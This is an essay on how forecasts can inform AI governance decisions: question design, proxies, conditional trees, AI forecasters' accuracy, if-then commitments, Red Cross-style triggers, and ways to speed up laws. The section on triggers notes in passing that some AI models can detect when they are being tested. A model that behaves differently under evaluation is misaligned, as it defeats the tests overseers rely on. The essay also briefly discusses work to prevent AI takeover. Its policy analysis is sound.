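FutureSearch sells what it calls decision forecasts. Its software tells an AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, then to forecast the outcome of each option, including other people's reactions. FutureSearch thinks this works under four conditions:

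- One particular person or organisation decides.
- The decider supplies the relevant context.
- The decision will come soon.
- The decision is hard to undo.

If a committee makes the decision, the forecaster starts to consider what would make its members agree, so the forecast again includes the shock that would prompt them to act. If the decision is far off or easy to reverse, the forecaster has to predict what else will happen in the meantime.

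A pause passed by Congress meets the condition about context, because its sponsors can supply the text. It meets none of the others, because hundreds of people decide, the vote may be months away, and a later Congress can repeal the law. FutureSearch admits that its method did not fix this example. A governor deciding whether to sign a finished bill comes much closer to meeting all the conditions. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one person chose between two options within weeks, though he could partly reverse the choice by signing SB 53 a year later.

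Of the other interventions, a data centre permit seems to fit best, because the authority has a detailed application and can't move the building afterwards. A training delay is less suitable because, although a chief executive can decide on it alone, they can also reconsider it every few weeks. Export controls are even less suitable if they are likely to become part of trade negotiations. For reversible decisions, the question should compare whole plans, such as keeping an export control until the end of 2028 or never imposing it.

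FutureSearch offers limited evidence. It has a track record for ordinary forecasts, but it judges its causal forecasts by reading the AI's reasoning. Its main use is in grantmaking, where a funder decides soon, with the grant application at hand, and usually can't get the money back.

Nobody can check a causal forecast directly in the real world, because only one of the options happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds that can be run repeatedly. In one test, AI models read a report on an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. The researchers ran each case 1,000 times to find the true range of outcomes. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

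The models did worse at conditional forecasts in a strategy game. Researchers told them one true fact about the game's future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. Where the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. None beat a simple base rate that ignored the fact. The researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so these models can probably do better. Still, the results suggest trusting an AI forecaster more about whether a law would help than about the size of its effect, which the cost-loss rule requires.

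### Questions that measure something else

In its first survey, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would say at that date that each scenario best matched actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

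Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is

$$0.20 \times 90\% + 0.80 \times 15\% = 30\%$$

Another panelist might be sure progress will be moderate but expect the panel to disagree, and also answer 30%. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and at least one said he had misread the question.

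The institute reasonably asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's answers. It accepted the criticism of its wording, and *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but readers can't calculate the probability they wanted from it. The institute could have asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid", which is just as easy to score.

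Even that probability would be hard to use, because the rapid scenario combines prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures and software engineering better than any human's. A legislator worried about cyberattacks cares mostly about the software engineering, which could arrive years before the novels. If only one part of a scenario would change the decision, the question should be about that part.

### Proxies that miss the danger

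A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses a set of tests as a proxy for general AI. In early December 2026, its estimate was 15 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, repeats the criteria. They require "a single unified software system" that can "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test". Judges talk with the AI and with people, and try to expose the AI. The system must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands.

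An AI system could automate AI research or break into a power company's network without the physical abilities the question requires, so either danger could arrive long before the question resolves. The question also requires a public announcement, but a company may use its most capable system internally for months before announcing it.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is an easier version with the opposite problem. It requires a system that can, among other things, pass a school mathematics exam and explore all the rooms of an old Atari game, and a company could train a model to do these things without making it dangerous. In late October 2025, forecasters expected such a system in October 2027 and the general AI system in June 2033. In the about 13 months since then, the estimate for the general system has moved more than three years earlier.

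Suppose the California legislature has to vote in mid-April 2027 on a bill that lets the state cap recursive self-improvement. With an urgency clause, the law would start on 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The clause matters only if the danger arrives between those dates. Metaculus' estimate of 2030 makes it look pointless, but that estimate is partly about robots. The legislature could ask instead:

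*Between 1 May and 31 December 2027, will Anthropic or OpenAI first reach the point where losing its AI systems would slow its research more than losing its human researchers?*

| | Metaculus question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | One system can pass every test, including robotics | A company depends more on AI than on people for its research |
| Unannounced systems | Don't count | Count |
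| Who settles it | Metaculus, from public evidence | METR, from evidence inside both companies |
| Period | Whenever it happens | The eight months that the clause would add |
| Forecast needed by | No deadline | 1 April 2027 |

Both companies would have to let METR publish a yes or no. If either company reached this point before May, the answer would be no, because the clause would come too late to prevent it. Forecasters should assume that the bill passes without the clause. Otherwise they might give a low probability because they expect the clause to work, and legislators might then drop the clause as unnecessary.

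A proxy can also be too lenient. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* reports that many AI companies' safety commitments were too vague to support forecasting questions about whether the companies would break them. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make it "unlikely" for non-state attackers to steal its model weights, without saying how unlikely.

Companies therefore got the benefit of the doubt under the draft question. Anthropic would break this promise only if credible reports showed that its leaders didn't consider theft unlikely and that it then made no attempt to improve security. A company with very poor security could pass that test. An official who needs to know whether the weights are safe should ask about the result of an attempted theft, as in the question about January pretraining.

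### Finding questions that resolve early

METR's answer to the California question would come after the vote. To learn something beforehand, legislators need other questions that resolve by early April and whose answers would change their forecast. *Conditional trees* are a method for finding such questions. A tree connects earlier events to a later outcome and shows how the outcome's probability would change after each event.

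For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change this estimate a lot. An event counted as plausible if the person gave it at least a 10% chance, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

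Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to measure how much each question would teach a forecaster. A simplified version of the measure is the average change in the forecast:

$$p\,|r_1 - r| + (1-p)\,|r_0 - r|$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the event, $r$ is the current forecast of the outcome, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the forecasts if the event does or doesn't happen. An event that would completely change someone's mind scores low if it is extremely unlikely.

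McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. One of the best asked whether AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

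This is encouraging, but it comes from eight people guessing how they would change their minds, and they may react differently when the events happen. The method also took more than 20 long interviews, which is too slow for a vote in four months. An informative question can still resolve too late. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective.

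Even an early and informative question may not affect the decision. Suppose legislators see a 12% chance that the danger arrives in the eight months, and their cost-loss ratio is 10%. They would include the urgency clause. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that METR reports by 31 March that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress at least 2.5 times as fast. The forecast would then rise to 30%, and without such a report it would fall to about 4%, in which case they would drop the clause. If the loss is 100 and the clause costs 10, waiting for METR reduces the expected cost from 10 to

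$$0.30 \times 10 + 0.70 \times 4.3 \approx 6$$

If the forecast had been 50%, the same METR report might have moved it to 80% or 37%. The average change would be larger, 18 percentage points instead of 11, but the report would have no value for this decision because the clause would pass the test either way. Anyone using conditional trees to plan an intervention should therefore look for events that could move the forecast across the cost-loss ratio.

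### What cheap AI forecasts change

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many short-range questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to show a real difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. But four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system in summer 2026.

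The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about its own test, with the caveat that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, reliably beat those prices. This matters for a new question about a law, which may have no market price to copy.

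AI forecasters can overestimate rare events and underestimate AI progress, and both errors affect decisions about AI risk. In Lee and colleagues' simulated-city study, events that happened 1.5% of the time received average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model. At a cost-loss ratio of 10%, that error could make a government pay for protection it doesn't need. Alexander reports that this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September.

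The main benefit of cheap AI forecasts is that a legislator can ask many more questions. An AI system can give a probability for each month of the decision window, for several versions of a bill, and with and without a shock. It can repeat these forecasts the day before the vote. If similarly worded questions get very different answers, the legislator has a reason to distrust them.

AI can also help write the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Judging by a sample of 100 that a person checked, about 4% of the questions needed to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and the agents settled about 95% correctly.

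Those questions came mostly from news articles and company forecasts, not from people with decisions to make, so the result shows that AI can write clear questions but not that it can write useful ones. Drafters can still use AI to test their own questions. They could write several invented news reports dated 2027, ask different AI systems to resolve the question from each report, and revise the criteria wherever the systems disagree.

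### A checklist for question writers

- **Decision.** Name the person or body that will choose, the options, and the probability at which the choice would change.
- **Deadline.** Give the last day on which a forecast could still affect the choice, and collect forecasts before then.
- **Window.** Ask for the probability that the danger arrives in the period when this choice would make a difference.
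- **Early resolution.** Add at least one question that will resolve before the deadline and could change the choice.
- **Source.** Say who will settle the answer and from what evidence, including what happens if a company keeps that evidence secret.
- **Cause.** Ask for the outcome under each option, starting from the same situation, and check the forecasters' reasons for events that would cause both the choice and the harm.

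## What can be done when an intervention takes longer than the warning allows?

A government that gets less warning than a measure needs can start on the parts that will be useful whenever they are needed, agree in advance on which observations will trigger the rest, or shorten the time the measure takes. None of these fully closes a one-year gap alone, but together they can close much of it, mainly because officials can prepare to implement a law while the legislature is still debating it.

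### Acting without waiting for a date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides AI policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as making sure government staff understand the technology, building the ability to test AI systems, and creating forums where countries can coordinate. Others make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near future if the danger is close, or a wait-and-see approach to workers' problems if it isn't.

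Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should be based on what models have been shown to do, and planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until job losses are visible, but the programmes to deliver it take years to legislate and set up, so a government has to build them beforehand.

People often defend early action by arguing that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. If dangerous AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and easy to trace to that failure. If it arrives in 2050, the early spending will still have paid for testing and monitoring. But Sarma and colleagues point out that early rules can favour large companies over start-ups and block defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. The argument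 also sets no limit on precautions, since a small chance of catastrophe could justify almost any of them. The cost-loss rule does set a limit, but only for someone willing to estimate the value of those lost innovations.

In 2025, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that a plan that would change with every small change in a forecast is probably too fragile, and that a pause on frontier AI development makes sense on a wide range of timelines. She also said people often make the mistake of giving up a project that would do the most good in 2029 for a faster but worse one, as if work unfinished by the forecast's median date counted for nothing.

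Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Broad Timelines*. On his timelines, a book has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same arithmetic, a law that takes two years would keep only 12% of its expected value under the revised forecast from the earlier worked example, which gave the danger an 88% chance of arriving within 24 months.

Several people replied to Elmore that even a campaign for a pause depends on timing. Campaigners have to guess whether the present US administration or a later one will take the main decisions, so that they can choose whether to spend their time on Republicans or Democrats. They also need to know whether a frightening incident is likely to come before the danger itself.

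The researcher Carl Shulman warned that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore thinks trying to time a campaign is overcomplicated, because people need a while to get used to an idea. One of her supporters cited research finding that American presidents win later votes in Congress more easily after winning earlier ones, which suggests that influence grows with use. But that evidence concerns presidents who had already won votes, and campaigners haven't yet won a pause.

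Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that the right actions are mostly the same across a reasonable range of timelines: better risk assessment, competent people in government, and serious regulation. He accepted that people should act differently if artificial general intelligence is one year away rather than a hundred. He recalled that he and his colleagues had confidently expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but that this hadn't helped them prepare very much.

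Shulman replied that dates matter a great deal for expensive measures. If powerful AI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, a given protection against it is worth paying twice as much for. *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant to Alignment* makes a case like Brundage's for technical research, but a commenter there objected that people in policy do use timelines to set priorities.

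Shulman's objection seems right for the interventions compared here. The revised forecast weakened the case for a slow law and greatly strengthened the case for a laboratory delay, so a government that can't do everything needs to know roughly which timeline it is on. Brundage's list is more useful for deciding what a government should start than for choosing between interventions.

The note "I no longer stand by this post" on the LessWrong copy of Brundage's essay probably comes from the person who posted the copy, though readers could easily take it for Brundage's own. Brundage's original has no such note, and the copy also includes a statement withdrawing support for a report by "Ajeya" that Brundage never mentions in the essay.

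But Brundage later changed his mind. He wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he listed forecasting AI progress among his research interests. By December 2024, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he was urging people to improve AI governance within months instead of planning to have an impact several years later. He wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. That regulation still doesn't exist, and a law that took two years to put in place would be taking effect now if work on it had started that December. Anyone who followed this advice and dropped a slow project may have given up protection they could have had today.

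Whether to keep a slow project depends on its purpose. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates *leverage*, which is how much good an effort does if a given timeline is right. Work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. People who can do the work themselves should focus on the shorter end of that range and funders on the longer end, because large sums take time to spend well.

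Work on improving a future without a takeover, for instance by preventing AI-enabled coups, probably has the most leverage if timelines are longer than ten years. Other strategies depend on timelines simply because they take many years to pay off. Forethought's examples include supporting junior politicians and building up AI safety research in China.

Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because power would be less likely to end up with a handful of people. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. For someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, a cut of about half a point in the 2027 case would do as much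 expected good as the one-point cut in the 2035 case.

A commenter on Ord's essay added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful on short ones. This seems right for laws. A power to stop a dangerous model would still be useful in 2035, but a licensing system that starts in 2029 would not help with a dangerous model in 2027.

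Measures that suit every timeline may be too weak for the shortest ones, and this is their most serious problem. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that such measures would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. But he also saw risks in bolder steps. Dramatic demonstrations of a particular misuse might persuade policymakers, but they could also give someone the idea, and if the misuse never happened, people would take later warnings less seriously. Sarma and colleagues likewise concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

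### Agreeing on triggers in advance

If a strong measure would be too burdensome today, a government or company can decide now what it will do and act when an agreed sign appears. This saves the time it would otherwise spend arguing then.

If-then commitments apply the idea to AI companies. As Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a company names the abilities it wouldn't be ready to handle, chooses tests for them, and lists the safeguards it will need when a model passes. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the company needs strong assurance that the model will refuse to help and that hackers can't steal its weights. If a model could automate AI research, the weights may need protection against theft by a state. A company that doesn't have the safeguards should stop advancing its models'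 abilities until it does.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, likes this approach because people can agree to it without agreeing on timelines. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away should expect few restrictions. In his experience, the commitments also change a company's priorities immediately, because managers see that unfinished security work could one day delay a product. Such a delay can happen, as Anthropic showed in November when it paused general releases over its misuse filters.

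The tests are a weak point. Painter expected models to score near the maximum soon, even on day-long research tasks, and worried that too few outside experts check whether companies interpret their tests correctly.

Some commitments also have an escape clause. A company that believes other developers' models already make the danger intolerably high may continue, provided it notifies the authorities and calls for government intervention. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company has such a clause, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

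Humanitarian organisations have more practice with triggers. A Red Cross *early action protocol* specifies which forecast to watch, what probability and lead time will trigger action, what local staff will do, and how much money they will get. Once the forecast reaches the threshold, the Red Cross federation's emergency fund pays out without new fundraising. In July 2017, the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave about $60 each to 1,039 poor households shortly before a flood peaked. Clemens Gros and colleagues compared them with similar households that got nothing, and found recipients ate better and were less likely to take out high-interest loans.

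The United Nations used a two-step trigger for flood aid in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies got ready when a longer-range forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a severe flood, and paid out when a second forecast, up to five days ahead, confirmed it. The UN released $5.2 million, and more than 23,000 households received about $53 each. According to an evaluation by Ashley Pople and colleagues, recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood.

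These results come from conditions that AI policy lacks. Forecasters can check a flood model against decades of records, and a public agency measures the river. AI companies mostly test their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A false alarm also does little harm in Bangladesh, because $53 helps a poor family even if the river stays low. Stopping a model by mistake does much more harm. The two-step design therefore seems the most useful part to copy. An early sign could trigger funding for inspectors, and only a later, firmer sign would trigger restrictions on a company.

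Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers will work for AI. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. Sarma and colleagues would instead use triggers to make officials reconsider their plans, for instance when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

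The history of missed milestones is weaker evidence than it looks, because no government had promised to do anything if AI passed a professional exam. A Red Cross protocol works because someone has already approved the action and set the money aside. Disputed thresholds are a more serious problem, and they affect even the first example of a trigger for reconsidering plans. The program that AI agents recreated in the MirrorCode benchmark might count as a project of several weeks, but in November the best models' 50% task time horizon was only about one working week. A trigger needs resolution criteria as careful as those of a forecasting question, and someone outside the company to apply them.

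It also has to come early enough. Suppose the remaining steps take $L$ months, testers need $\ell$ months to notice a crossing, and the task time horizon doubles every $d$ months. If the danger begins at a horizon of $h$ hours, the trigger should be no higher than

$$h \times 2^{-(L+\ell)/d}$$

Suppose the danger level is the 291 hours in Bova's simulation, the doubling time is four months, and the detection lag is two months. If a measure needs six more months, its trigger should be set at a quarter of 291 hours, or about 73. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the best models would reach that level around March 2027. For a law that needs 24 months, the trigger would be just over 3 hours, about the level of GPT-5 in August 2025. With so little warning left, a trigger can start the last steps of a law but comes far too late to start the drafting.

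### Shortening the lead time

A legislature can save time by having an agency ready before it passes a law, leaving the details to that agency, and starting the simplest duties first. Karen Kornbluh combines several of these methods in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). She wants an expert safety agency with its own source of funding, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

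The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, only three months after Congress created it in October 1974, because it took over staff and rules from the Atomic Energy Commission. A new AI regulator could start as quickly only if the testing centre were already much larger, so enlarging the centre now would shorten the lead time of almost any later law.

A legislature can save time by delegating decisions to agencies. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly under which Congress would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Agencies often miss such deadlines, so Kornbluh would add default rules that take effect automatically if they do.

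Congress used this method for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying certain untreated wastes after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for them. Companies that would normally gain from delay then had a reason to want the standards on time. For AI, the default could be a ban on releasing models above a certain level of ability until the standards exist. Kornbluh's proposal that companies prove a model meets safety standards would have a similar effect, because unfinished tests would delay the release instead of leaving the public unprotected.

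Putting a law into effect in stages brings some protection sooner. Companies can report incidents as soon as there is somewhere to send the reports, while audits have to wait for trained auditors. Staging helps little if the early duties are weak, as they often are.

Emergency orders are fastest because officials can carry out a decision without writing a new rule, but they may still wait for a disaster before they decide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, can ground a type of aircraft, and it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, and by December an FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency could have grounded it at any time in those months.

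Officials can also act on a mistaken diagnosis. In 1979, the FAA grounded the DC-10 for more than five weeks after a crash that investigators attributed to damage from improper maintenance. If officials wrongly suspended an AI company's model for five weeks, the company could lose much of its lead over its rivals.

The deeper objection to fast powers is that people can abuse them. In February 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution. A president with the power to shut down AI models could use it, or threaten to use it, against a company that had criticised the government.

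Kornbluh's own account strengthens this worry. She writes that industry capture and slow procedures already hampered independent agencies, and that the Supreme Court has since let the president fire most of their heads at will. The same agency might therefore do nothing under one president and punish opponents under another. She would let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. This is a sensible remedy for inaction, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than the warning allows. A better protection against abuse would be to have emergency orders expire within weeks unless the legislature renews them, and to let a court see the evidence in the meantime.

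### A two-year law with a one-year warning

Suppose Congress starts work in January 2027 on a law requiring outside verification of frontier models. Congress needs 12 months to pass the law, officials need six to write the rules, and verifiers need six to get licences and finish their first assessments. Forecasters give a 25% chance that the danger arrives within six months, 50% within 12 and 70% within 24. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the probability rises evenly between the dates.

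If each step waits for the one before, the law starts working in month 24 and arrives in time in 30% of cases. The government can improve on this by immediately starting the work that is useful on any timeline. While Congress debates, the testing centre can hire staff, draft the rules and test them with willing companies. If only three months' work remains after the vote, the law starts working in month 15.

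Congress can also split the bill. A short bill, attached to one already moving through Congress, might pass in four months and take another month to implement. It would let officials suspend a model for a few weeks if the model reached an agreed test result.

| Plan | Works from | Chance that the danger comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the one before | Month 24 | 30% |
| Preparation during the debate | Month 15 | 45% |
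| Emergency power in a short bill | Month 5 | 79% |

The emergency power would protect less well than the full law. Suppose it averts 40% of the loss from a danger that arrives between months 5 and 15, and the full law averts 80% after that. The original plan averts 0.30 × 80%, or 24% of the expected loss. Preparing early and adding the emergency power averts

$$(0.79 - 0.45) \times 40\% + 0.45 \times 80\% \approx 50\%$$

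This still leaves half of the loss. If a danger arrives before month 5, neither law would be in force. Only officials using existing powers or the companies themselves could respond, for example by the companies pacing their development to gain time. Models could also pass the trigger before anyone can use it. If the best models' task time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would be about 120 hours by month 5 (June 2027), well past the 73-hour trigger calculated above. Officials might therefore have to decide on their first day with the new powers.

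Congress might also pass the short bill and lose interest in the long one. An expiry date for the emergency power would press legislators to finish the full law, but if they failed, no protection would be left. It seems safer to set a default rule. The short bill could include a simple verification duty that begins in month 15 unless Congress has replaced it by then. Adding this duty would make the short bill harder to pass, and each month of delay would lower its 79% chance of arriving in time by about four percentage points.
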